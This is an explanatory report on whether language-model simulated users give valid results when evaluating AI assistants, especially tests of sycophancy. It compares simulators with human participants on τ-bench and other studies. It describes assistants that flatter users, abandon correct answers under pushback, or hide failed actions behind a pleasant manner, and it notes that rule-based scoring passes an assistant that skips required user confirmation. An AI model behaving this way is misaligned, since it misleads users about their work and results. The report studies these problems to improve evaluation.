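# Validity of simulated users for evaluating long AI-human collaborations

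## What simulated users are and what would make them valid

A simulated user, or user simulator, is a language model that writes the human's side of a conversation with an AI assistant. Researchers use simulated users to test assistants, and sometimes to train them, because recruiting people is slow and expensive. The simplest kind, the role-played simulator, is a general chat model prompted to act as a user, with no further training. A fine-tuned simulator has been trained further on messages that real people sent to chatbots. With either kind, a test is informative only if the assistant would have behaved much the same way with people.

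That condition matters a great deal for measuring sycophancy, which is an assistant's excessive agreement with, flattery of or deference to the user. Sycophancy is a response to something the user does, so an assistant can only back down from a correct answer if the user disputes it, and can only endorse a poor plan if the user proposes one. If simulated users dispute and propose less often than people do, or at different moments, the measurement will be inaccurate even when the scoring is flawless.

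### The simulation loop

The usual example is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark that *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes as widely adopted. Each task begins with a written instruction for model A, the simulated user. In one retail task, model A plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop permits only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The instruction also gives Mei a persona (in debt, sad today and very brief). Model B, the assistant under test, does not see this instruction. It has the shop's policy document and software tools for reading and changing the order database.

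Model A opens with a request. Model B replies, calling its tools when necessary. Model A then writes the next message based on its instruction and the conversation so far, which includes model B's messages but not its tool calls. The turns alternate until model A writes a stop marker. Both models generate their words partly at random, so the same task unfolds differently on each run. Yao and colleagues therefore report both the ordinary success rate and the chance that an assistant succeeds in all *k* attempts at a task.

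The shop accepts only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei cannot have both. A rule then scores the episode 1 if it meets two conditions and 0 otherwise. First, the final database must match the single correct outcome, in which the water bottle is returned and nothing else changes. Second, the assistant's messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64, the two possible savings. Other benchmarks replace the rule with a judge model, a language model that grades the transcript against written criteria.

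Scoring by rule takes little compute and is repeatable, but it misses some errors. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an assistant that breaks the shop's policy by processing the return without asking Mei to confirm can still score 1. The rule also restricts the user, because every instruction has to lead to exactly one correct end state. If Mei decided halfway through to keep the bottle, the score would no longer be valid. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote instructions until they found no ambiguity left, and ran each retail task more than 40 times to catch faulty ones.

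Recent benchmarks still use this design. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, describes a telecom domain in which the user also has tools, so the assistant must talk the customer through repairing a phone. It also reports that τ-bench, even after revisions, contains tasks with no solution or no single right answer. *T1-Bench* (2026) applies the same design, with two prompted models, to a wider range of services.

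### Writing the user's turns and rating the assistant

In τ-bench the simulated user only talks. In many other tests a model also delivers the user's verdict on the assistant, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, who put 451 people in the place of τ-bench's simulated customer, treat these as separate roles with separate errors. The notation of Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, makes the division explicit. A user simulator π_u draws each message from a distribution

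y_t ~ π_u( · | I_u, S_u, H_{t−1} ),

where I_u is what the user knows and wants, S_u is a style of writing and H_{t−1} is the conversation so far. The assistant π_a answers from its own, different information. A rater π_r grades the finished conversation, or the document or solution that came out of it. The difference in information is essential, because an assistant that already had everything in I_u could finish the task without talking to anyone.

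*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) teaches simulators to rate the assistant after every turn. On the conversations that Dou and colleagues collected, the averages of those ratings tracked the participants' own ratings better than the averages from prompted models did.

A model that simulates users well may still rate assistants poorly, and vice versa. If the simulated user never objects, an assistant that would give in under pressure looks firm, however good the rater is. If the rater favours warm, approving answers, it will give a flatterer high marks even when the transcript is realistic. A sycophancy test that uses one model for both jobs can suffer from both errors, and both make the assistant look less sycophantic than it is.

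### Sessions, long collaborations and the cost of studying people

A session is one sitting of conversation. A τ-bench task has only one session, so the simulated user Mei Davis has no earlier conversations with the agent. In records of real use, the researcher has to decide where one session ends. For example, Kruff, Kreutz and colleagues (2025) in *Sim4IA-Bench* grouped queries to an academic search engine using a time window of a few minutes and a minimum topic similarity, then checked the groups by hand.

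A long collaboration has many sessions, linked by files, the assistant's stored memory or the user's own recollection. Someone might spend six weeks on a grant application with an assistant, returning after a few days with a colleague's criticisms and only a hazy idea of why the last draft dropped a section. Sycophancy can compound across sessions in a way that a single session cannot reveal. If the assistant praises a weak aim in the first week, the user may base the budget on it in the fourth.

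Studies that follow people through such work are rare, most obviously because of their cost. Dou and colleagues spent about $10,000 to collect 909 conversations, each a little over 20 minutes long, from 107 crowdworkers paid $20 an hour. At the same wage, having 50 people work with each of the same nine assistants for three hours a week over six weeks would cost $162,000 in wages alone.

People also drop out. If one participant in ten leaves each week, 53% remain after six weeks, and they are unlikely to be a random sample, because the people whom the assistant annoyed have the most reason to leave. Repeating the study is even harder, because a second round of recruitment brings a different pool of users, as Dou and colleagues point out. In their data, when two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the interaction differed in 78.5% of pairs, and by more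 than one point out of ten in 41.9%. Simulated users are appealing for studying long collaborations because they cost little, never quit and can start again from an identical prompt, but almost all the evidence about their realism comes from short collaborations.

### Simulators before language models

User simulation began with spoken dialogue systems such as automated flight booking by telephone. Designers wanted these systems to learn by trial and error when to ask, confirm or give up. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) explains that this took far more conversations than people could supply. Rule-based simulators gave a fixed response to each situation, while statistical ones used probabilities. The bigram model of 1997 picked the caller's next action using P(a_u | a_s), the probability of a user action given the system's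 last action, and ignored everything earlier. Later simulators added a goal. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) introduced one that kept a goal and a stack of things still to say, with "bye" at the bottom. A system that learned from it completed 145 of 160 dialogues with 40 real people, so a crude simulator can be good enough for training. Two results from 2005 were less encouraging. *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Schatzmann, Georgila and Young) found that simple statistics could still separate simulated dialogues from real ones, and suggests that real callers may hang up sooner when progress is slow. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues), a booking system that learned from the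 bigram model scored 129.9 points when tested on that same model, against 108.2 for the best hand-built system, but only 62.9 when tested on a more sophisticated user model.

### Valid for what?

The drop from 129.9 to 62.9 shows that an assistant may score well with a simulated user for little reason other than that it fits that simulator. Here, a simulator is valid if it supports the particular conclusion that a researcher wants to draw about people. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) starts from the simulator's purpose, because training a system and comparing finished systems place different requirements on a simulator. In *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, Bernard and Balog (2024) turn this into two objectives. A simulator used for training should act as users do, while one used for evaluation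 should predict how well the assistant performs with users. They found cases in which one simulator beat another on the first objective but lost to it on the second.

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction within evaluation in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. Content validity is whether the simulated dialogues resemble real ones, and concurrent validity is whether the resulting scores match the scores from real dialogues. They argue that researchers have mostly checked only concurrent validity. But scores can match by accident. A simulator may make the assistant's work easier by volunteering every detail and harder by never repairing a misunderstanding. These two errors may cancel out for one assistant but not for another.

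Checking content validity takes more than reading a few transcripts. Liu and colleagues compare whole sets of dialogues on eight dimensions:

- the length of the user's messages
- the user's intents
- feedback to the assistant
- emotion
- style of language
- disclosure of personal details
- apparent knowledge
- errors of grammar and spelling

Real users in the data wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-4o-mini, prompted to act as a human user, wrote 418. Any one of its conversations might pass for a talkative person's, but a whole population of users that talkative would be strange.

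Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, give the clearest case of this gap. They fine-tuned small models on a telecom company's support chats and asked 16 volunteers to compare the results with real chats. The best small model's chats nearly tied with the real ones for realism, at 1103 to 1111 on a rating computed from the volunteers' pairwise votes. Yet a classifier trained to separate the two sets was right 97.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o-mini came last with the volunteers, at 845. As a judge, it gave its own simulated customers 4.98 out of 5 for coherence and the real customers 4.52. A judge model is therefore a poor substitute for human data when deciding whether a simulator is realistic.

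Concurrent validity also comes in several strengths. Agreement on levels means the simulator yields the same rates as people. Agreement on rankings means it puts assistants in the same order as tests with people do. Agreement on individuals means it responds as a given person would. Suppose users dispute a correct answer, and a researcher counts how often each of three assistants gives in. The figures below are invented.

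| Assistant | With people | With simulator X | With simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 14% | 20% |
| B | 22% | 9% | 12% |
| C | 12% | 4% | 2% |

Both simulators rank the assistants correctly but get every level wrong. A company that wants the least sycophantic assistant can use either simulator and will pick C. But if a company requires that an assistant give in no more than 15% of the time, it would release all three based on simulator X, although only C meets that limit with people. Bernard and Balog make the same criticism of an earlier definition of validity that required only the correct ranking. If two assistants succeed with people 10% and 20% of the time, a simulator that reports 5% and 80% satisfies that definition.

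Simulator Y also gets the differences between assistants exactly right, because its rates are all ten points too low. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) studied errors of this kind in survey answers, using six language models to imitate respondents from 12 countries. About 58% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all six, and 65% of that common part was the same in every country, so subtracting one country from another removed that 65%. The average error was modestly lower for differences between countries (0.166) than for levels (0.199). Checking whether several simulators agree cannot expose the common part of the error, because they all share it.

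Sycophancy tests probably would not benefit even this much. A bias cancels only if it shifts every assistant's score by the same amount. A simulated user that seldom objects hides most of the weakness of an assistant that gives in under pressure but barely changes the score of one that does not, so the differences between assistants shrink, as in the column for simulator X.

Differences between individual users matter most in long collaborations. If users object in 20% of sessions, each user might have a 20% chance of objecting in any session, or a fifth of users might always object and the rest never. Single-session tests can't distinguish these populations. But after ten sessions, about 11% of users in the first population will never have objected (0.8 to the tenth power), compared with 80% in the second. An over-agreeable assistant can go furthest wrong with these silent users, and a simulator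 with the correct average objection rate could miss nearly all of them.

### Four behaviours to check

A sycophancy test does not need simulated users to have content validity in every respect. For example, it may do little harm if they make no typing errors. But four behaviours are directly relevant to testing whether an assistant agrees too readily or skips questions it should have asked.

Pushback is a user's objection, correction, complaint or refusal in response to what the assistant did. It tests whether the assistant keeps a correct position under pressure. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) distinguishes the level of pushback from its sensitivity to the assistant's stance, meaning how much more users object after the assistant challenges their view than after it endorses it. If a simulator objected only to real mistakes, giving in would always be the right response,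 and the test could never catch an assistant that yields to a user who is wrong.

Users also change their minds. They may do so because the assistant gave a good reason, because it sounded confident, or because something happened between sessions. An assistant should help a user pursue a new goal, but it should not find new merits in every plan the user proposes. An evaluation can't distinguish these two behaviors if the simulated user's goal never changes.

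The effect of flattery depends on the person. Some people discount praise from a machine, some enjoy it and carry on as before, and some become more confident in a bad idea. If simulated users thank the assistant and move on, a test can measure how often the assistant compliments them but not whether the compliments changed their later decisions.

The last behaviour is answering clarifying questions. If a simulated user gives all the details of a task at the start, an assistant that never asks questions isn't penalised. Simulated users who answer every question promptly and precisely also distort the result, because they make asking look more productive than it would be with people who reply "not sure", answer half of the question or lose patience at the third one.

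## How people and simulated users differ on the same tasks

The most direct way to check a simulated user is to give its task to a person and keep everything else the same. Zhou and colleagues did this with 165 τ-bench tasks from the retail and airline domains. Participants read the instruction that the simulated customer normally receives and played that customer in a chat window. They typed a stop command when they thought the task was finished, then filled in a survey about the assistant, which was GPT-5.2 throughout. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, so the 451 participants produced 495 conversations in total. Thirty-one language models then played the same customers with the same assistant.

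With three groups, the researchers could compare people with other people. Any two samples of customers differ a little, so a simulator can't fairly be expected to match one group of people more closely than another group of people does.

The participants were paid volunteers living in the United States, and 89% reported English as their primary language. A GPT-5 judge screened their conversations for effort and faithfulness to the role, and the results include only those that passed. In a check on 51 conversations, the judge rejected 15, but one of the researchers considered 6 of those acceptable. Screening removes spam, but it may also remove participants who were curt, careless or off-script. Simulators probably imitate these people worst, so the measured gap could be somewhat too small.

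### Turning behaviour into a score

Zhou and colleagues count features of the user's messages, such as the share of turns that contain "please", "thanks" or "sorry". For each feature *m*, they compare the simulator's value M_m with the human value H_m using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

Dice_m = 100 × 2 min(M_m, H_m) / (M_m + H_m)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs. Its Dice score for politeness is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48, where equal values would give 100. The score depends only on the ratio between the two values. A simulator that does something twice or half as often as people scores 67, whether the two values are 1% and 2% of turns or 40% and 80%. The values are averages over many conversations, so a simulator could score 100 even if no simulated customer resembled any real one.

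Averaging these scores gives four behavioural dimensions. Communication style (D1) includes politeness, message length and how much that length varies. Information pattern (D2) covers how many details the user gives and how early. Clarification (D3) covers questions and expressions of certainty or doubt. Error reaction (D4) covers emotion, accusations and changes of strategy.

The fifth component is the calibration error, the average gap between the assistant's success rate with simulated users and with people. The researchers sort the tasks into groups by difficulty and calculate

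ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × | p_sim(b) − p_human(b) |

where n_b is the number of tasks in group *b*, N is the total number of tasks, and the two values of *p* are the success rates in that group. Suppose that half of the tasks are hard and half are easy, and that the assistant succeeds with people on 40% and 80% of them. A simulator that yields 50% and 70% matches the overall human rate of 60% exactly, but its calibration error is 10 points. Grouping exposes errors that cancel out between hard and easy tasks. It can't expose those that cancel out within a group.

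The last component, Eval, measures how closely a model's survey ratings match people's. It is 100 × (1 − MAE), where MAE is the average size of the difference between the two sets of ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The User-Sim Index is the plain average of all six:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

| Component | People against other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Highest of the 31 simulators |
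|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 60.8 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 88.9 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 83.1 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| Success rates, 100 × (1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 78.3 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 76.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator, at 76.0, compared with 92.7 for people. The simulators' largest shortfalls were in style and ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did as well as people on success rates, with a calibration error of 0.081, the same as one group of people measured against the others. But its overall index was only 60.3 because its behaviour was so unlike people's. Comparing only success rates would have made it look like the most realistic simulated customer. More capable models also do not reliably make better simulated customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored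 74.7, while the much later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

A high index would not guarantee a sound simulator either. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the metrics on ten deliberately faulty versions of a simulator, including one that approved broken work, one that gave all its requirements in its opening messages, and one that pursued the wrong goal. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index did not reliably drop for any of the ten. Three other published sets of metrics each detected five or six. The team's own new set detected all ten, although the team had also chosen the faults. The sessions involved building things such as apps and design assets, so the index might do better on customer service. But word counts probably change little when a simulated customer approves a broken product in its usual tone, and that approval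 matters far more than the tone in a test for sycophancy.

### How the customers behaved

People were much terser than the simulators. They wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, while GPT-4o did so in 1.0%. In one retail task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed only those. GPT-4o replied in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and thanked the assistant for its help. GPT-4o needed three turns for the task, while the person needed eight.

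Both customers gave the same two facts when asked, but the assistant's first attempt to look up the person's account failed. Some of the extra turns therefore came from the assistant's error rather than from the person withholding information. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to people revealing information only when prompted, which is part of the explanation.

The wider counts do show simulated users front-loading, or giving all the details of a task at the start. On a subset of 50 tasks, people used 32% of their words in their first two turns, while GPT-5-mini used 43%. UserLM, a fine-tuned simulator, gave 4.8 identifiers (such as order numbers and email addresses) per turn, while people gave 2.6.

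Some simulators expressed more uncertainty than people did, and others expressed less. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its turns, compared with 7.3% for people. In a task about exchanging luggage, the person asked once whether the exchange was possible, while GPT-4o wondered if it was cursed with bad luck and said it was crossing its fingers. UserLM hedged in 3.0% of its turns and used words of certainty about ten times as often as people did.

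The reactions to errors are the most relevant to sycophancy, because a simulated user who works around an error doesn't make the assistant choose between defending its answer and giving way. In one airline task, the assistant opened the wrong reservation. The human customer said so, then repeated it bluntly when the confusion continued. When GPT-4o played the customer in the same task and a similar confusion arose, it apologised, admitted that it didn't know which booking was which and told the assistant to add three bags to one of them. Across all tasks, GPT-4o changed its strategy or request in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people.

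These figures come from matching words and patterns, which is a rough method. For example, "sorry" counts as polite even in a human customer's message "No, sorry, that's the wrong reservation", and "instead" counts as a change of strategy even when a customer is asking for red luggage instead of blue. Zhou and colleagues also counted error reactions over all turns, without checking that an error had just occurred, and they warn that the measure does not show how users respond to a particular failure. The finding on style is more reliable. A separate language model trained to judge formality classed 70% of simulated turns as formal, against 52% of human turns.

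*Lost in Simulation*, in which Seshadri and colleagues had people play the customer on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, also found more politeness in simulated customers (39.2% of turns against 19.9%). But the simulated customers' messages were about as long as people's, at 13.4 words per turn for GPT-4o and between 11 and 15 for the various human groups. So simulated users were more polite in both studies, but whether they are long-winded seems to depend on the model, the instructions or the participants.

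### Easier customers and kinder ratings

The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". The human figure comes from 495 conversations, so its sampling error is about four points either way, too small to explain the 14-point gap. The assistant succeeded less often with each of the four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions, which would make these simulated customers hard to serve for an unrealistic reason.

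Newer models have not closed the gap. In *MIMESIS* (2026), Phan, Huynh and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash play τ-bench customers, and the assistant succeeded on 82.4% to 84.4% of tasks, compared with 63.6% with people. The human figure is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues obtained with GPT-5.2 as the assistant, whereas the assistant in the new simulated runs was GPT-5.5. If the human figure was reused from that earlier study, part of the apparent 20-point gap is due to a better assistant. Comparing the simulators with each other is safer because they all used the same assistant. Models trained specifically to simulate users came within 10.3 points of the human figure, closer than any general model.

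A difference in style does not always change the outcome. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) describes a robot that asks a user for help finding the right object. On 50 tasks, human answers averaged 4.3 words and simulated answers averaged 30.2, yet the robot succeeded 27 times with people and 29 times with the simulator. A few words are often enough to pick out an object, and the robot's extra failures with people came mainly when a short answer did not distinguish the target from similar objects nearby. With only 50 tasks, though, the study could easily have missed a difference as large as the one in τ-bench.

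To compare ratings, Zhou and colleagues had models fill in the same survey as the participants about the same conversations, which separates errors in judging from errors in acting. GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was close to the average for the simulators, overestimated the assistant's human-likeness by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%. It also overestimated how willing people would be to use the assistant again by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. It was slightly harsher than people about whether the task had succeeded.

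The results of the benchmark's scoring rule also differed from participants' judgments. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed under the rule to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either judgment can be wrong. The rule can reject an acceptable alternative, or score a correct refusal the same as a completed task. But customers can't see the order database, so they may leave happy about a change that the assistant never made. This is a particular worry with sycophantic assistants, whose pleasant manner can hide a poor result. Researchers need both the database and the user's opinion to find such cases.

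These findings concern how closely simulators match people in absolute levels. The human participants used only one assistant, so the study can't show whether simulators would rank several assistants in the same order as people would. Zhou and colleagues repeated the simulated conversations for five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant, and the order of those simulators stayed much the same. This suggests that some simulators are consistently closer to people than others. But no people talked to the second assistant, so simulators' and people's rankings of the two assistants still can't be compared.

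### The simulator, the dialect and the age of the customer

Seshadri and colleagues tested how much the results depend on which model plays the customer and which people it stands for. In the first part, which involved no human participants, they kept GPT-4o as the assistant on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulator. The success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The largest difference is almost 9 points, enough to separate one assistant from the next on many leaderboards. Its exact size is uncertain because each figure averages only three runs, which varied by around three points.

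For the second part, Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American participants were either White speakers of Standard American English (SAE) or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age bands. Participants elsewhere were all aged 18 to 34. Each of these nine groups had about 40 people, except AAVE speakers over 55, a group of 22. Each participant completed four of the 18 tasks. The researchers removed names and personality traits from the instructions and asked participants to converse as they normally would.

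| Age | SAE: success rate | SAE: calibration error | AAVE: success rate | AAVE: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| All | 50.6% | 11.7 | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The overall difference of 11 points between the two American groups remained after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. Among people over 55, it was almost 19 points. Differences between countries were smaller and could have been due to chance. Young participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates of 46.2%, 43.5% and 43.7%, and calibration errors of 18.9, 15.6 and 17.6 points.

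Every group was compared with the same simulated results, which by design averaged 50%, close to the 50.6% for SAE speakers. A group with a lower success rate will tend to have a higher calibration error for that reason alone. The table shows that one default customer can't represent groups whose results differ this much. It doesn't show that GPT-4o imitated AAVE poorly, because nobody had asked it to imitate any dialect.

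The cause of the difference is less clear. The study selected participants by race and dialect together, based on their own descriptions, so it can't separate the effects of the two. Message length and politeness don't explain the difference either. SAE and AAVE speakers wrote about the same number of words per turn (12.6 and 12.4) and were polite about equally often (19.1% and 19.7% of turns), but the assistant took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of AAVE speakers' conversations, against 25.2% for SAE speakers. A simulator could match both groups on length and politeness and still miss whatever caused the assistant's errors.

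The failures also had different causes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the assistant alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of the failures with people. Human customers more often caused the failure by being ambiguous, misunderstanding something or doing only part of what their instructions required. A developer who studied only simulated failures would work on the assistant's execution and could overlook how it handles a confused customer.

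### How much is regression to the mean?

Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulated users underestimate success on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones. On the hardest tasks, the American participants succeeded 30.8% of the time and the simulated users never did. On tasks where simulated users succeeded 60% of the time, people did so 39.0% of the time.

Part of this pattern could be regression to the mean. When researchers select cases for an extreme result that was partly luck, a second measurement will usually be less extreme. GPT-4o played both the customer and the assistant five times per task. The researchers set each task's difficulty level by its number of successes, from none to five, and picked three tasks at each level. They then used the same five runs to calculate the simulated success rate. If the simulated pair would succeed on a task 20%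 of the time in the long run, it has a 33% chance of failing all five runs (0.8 to the fifth power). The task would then enter the comparison with a simulated rate of zero, and people could only do as well or better.

The size of the effect can be roughly estimated by assuming that, before any runs, every long-run success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. A task with *k* successes in five runs then has an expected long-run rate of (k + 1)/7. If the same simulated customer tried the tasks again, those with no successes would average 14% and those with three would average 57%.

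So luck could account for 14 of the 31 points between simulated users and people on the hardest tasks, but only 3 of the 21 points on the moderate tasks. Even those 3 are doubtful. GPT-4o averaged 67.8% across all retail tasks, so a task with a measured rate of 60% should tend to come out higher in a second set of runs, further from the human result. Regression to the mean is therefore a good partial explanation for the underestimate on hard tasks but a poor one for the overestimate on moderate tasks. However, the overestimate depends on just three tasks, and one unusual task could have a large influence on it.

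The calibration error is inflated too. Under the same assumption, it would be about 8.6 points even if people behaved exactly like the simulated customer, or closer to 5 if most tasks are nearly always or nearly never solved. The reported error of 15.1 points for all American participants is well above this range, but the 11.7 points for SAE speakers is closer to it.

Another result from Seshadri and colleagues also suggests that the difficulty levels are unstable. When they told the simulated customer to be less polite and reran the tasks, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. They take this as evidence that the levels are sensitive to the prompt, but the calculation above predicts about 11 moves from simply rerunning the tasks with the original prompt.

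The remedy is to use one set of runs to sort the tasks and a fresh set to measure success. Zhou and colleagues did something similar by averaging difficulty over all 31 simulators, so luck in any one simulator's runs had little effect on the difficulty estimates. Their comparison between groups of people shows that an error of 8.1 points can be expected by chance. Most of their simulators had errors between 8 and 14 points.

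### People with their own reasons for asking

Paid participants who play a scripted customer are an imperfect standard for judging simulated users, because they don't own the air purifier and lose nothing if the refund fails. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) makes this criticism of the human baseline in Zhou and colleagues' study, and points out that τ-bench's simulated user can't decline its goal, so the benchmark can't represent a customer who loses interest. Role-play could distort the comparison in either direction. Participants who have agreed to finish a task may be more patient than real customers, which would make the simulators look more realistic than they are. But people paid by the task may type as little as possible, which would exaggerate how terse customers are.

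One solution is to start from conversations that people began for their own purposes. Liu and colleagues did so in realsim, a framework that compares real and simulated dialogues on the eight dimensions listed in the previous section. From two public collections of chatbot logs, they selected 1,000 real dialogues in which the user spent at least four turns on a single task. The dialogues covered 16 domains, from computer hardware and nutrition to job applications and songwriting. A language model summarised each user's aim in fewer than 20 words, and a simulator then pursued that aim with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The researchers tested UserLM and three general models, each with both a generic persona and one invented to suit the task.

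The real users here also wrote tersely, as the word counts in the previous section show. Nobody was paying them to finish quickly, so terseness can't be only a habit of paid participants.

To compare feedback, Liu and colleagues labelled each user turn with a category such as praise, criticism or a request to try again. They then measured how far the proportions of each label differed between real and simulated users, using total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences, expressed here from 0 (identical proportions) to 100 (no overlap). The general models scored between 25 and 45, mainly because they gave far more positive feedback than people did. UserLM, whose training data included one of the two collections, scored 6.7.

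Simulated users also disclosed more about themselves, often mentioning relationships, past activities and plans. The distance for personal disclosure was between 50 and 58 for general models with a generic persona, and between 78 and 92 with a persona that suited the task, apparently because simulated users tend to mention details from their persona, such as a recent diabetes diagnosis. The extra disclosure makes personalisation look easier than it is, because the assistant learns the user's circumstances without asking or inferring them. It could also make the assistant look more sycophantic than it would be with people, by giving it more personal details to flatter or defer to.

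Real and simulated users also made different requests. In the job application domain, real users mostly wanted the chatbot to write or edit something, while GPT-4o-mini asked for advice on how to do it. Giving advice and producing a finished CV present different opportunities for sycophancy, so a test with simulated users could measure the wrong ones. The general models reproduced much of the variation in requests across domains, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.88, but were worse at reproducing the variation in feedback, such as praise and complaints, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.45.

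Realsim studies users with real motives, but its comparison with simulators is not controlled. The logs predate GPT-4o-mini, so the real users were talking to different and mostly weaker assistants, and some of the simulators' extra praise may have been deserved. A language model also assigned the labels, and the set used to check them contained too little criticism to establish well how accurately the model labels it.

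Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, found that simulated users were more approving than people by an even wider margin. They collected 2,124 conversations from 146 people and 1,856 from simulated users, all about planning a trip, a meal, a gift or a course of study. The human participants described their own tastes and could reject a task that didn't fit their lives, which made the role-play less artificial. Simulated users gave positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 25% for people, and promised to follow the assistant's advice in 95.6%, compared with 13.6% for people. They also rated the assistant's answers higher for detail, practicality and variety, averaging more than 1.9 out of 2 on each, while people averaged between 1.57 and 1.66.

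This comparison is also imperfectly matched, because people talked to assistants from several companies while simulated users talked only to GPT models, and the two groups had different mixes of tasks. Those differences might explain a few percentage points of extra praise, but hardly a rise from a quarter of conversations to nearly all of them. The excess approval also appears in realsim, whose users had real needs, and in the ratings Zhou and colleagues collected. It is among the best-supported differences between people and simulated users, and the one most likely to interfere with a test of flattery.

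All of these conversations were short. People averaged 4.4 turns in Wang and colleagues' study and 7 in realsim, where the simulated users had to continue until the fourth turn and stop after the tenth. Wang and colleagues' participants completed an average of 14.5 conversations each, but these were separate tasks that did not continue work from an earlier session. The studies therefore compared how people and simulated users treat an assistant within a single task, and included no cases in which a person returned to earlier work and found that the assistant's advice had been wrong.

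## Why language models make agreeable users, and attempts to change it

The excess approval found in almost every comparison with people probably comes from how chat models are trained. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which includes furious complaints and bored one-word replies as well as polite letters. They then train it to respond the way people want an assistant to respond, a stage called post-training. A role-played simulator is the resulting chat model with only a prompt added. Assistant bias is such a model's tendency to stay helpful, polite and goal-directed, as an assistant would, while playing the user.

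If assistant bias explains the approval, a simulated user should take on the assistant's role whenever the conversation gives it an opening. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o playing the user in two sets of 2,000 conversations. In the first set, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o tried to answer in 61% of cases. In the second set, the assistant failed to answer a question and proposed a different topic. Asked who sang "I'm a Nut", for example, it offered to explore unusual musical instruments. GPT-4o dropped its original question in 29% of cases. Naous and colleagues suspect that this is the same sycophancy already seen in assistant models. If so, a sycophancy test that uses a role-played simulator puts a sycophantic model in the user's role as well as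 the assistant's.

Neither test had human participants, and real people might also guess the answer or take up the new topic. The strength of the bias varies between models. GPT-4o-mini slipped in only 20% and 11% of cases, despite being the weaker assistant.

Comparing models with and without post-training gives more direct evidence. Naous and colleagues trained user simulators from both versions of Llama 3 8B and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to people's actual messages. On conversations from a collection not included in the training data, the simulator trained from the post-trained version had a perplexity of 27.3, while the one trained from the base model had a perplexity of 14.9 or lower. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern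 in a preliminary experiment on writing tasks, where a base version of Qwen3.5-4B behaved more like real users than the post-trained version did. Post-training therefore seems to be the source of the problem, although these comparisons don't show which part of it is responsible.

### A direction for the user's role

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the bias inside a model. As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers can often find a direction in this space that corresponds to a trait or a role. Jeong and colleagues tried to find the direction that leads from "assistant" to "user".

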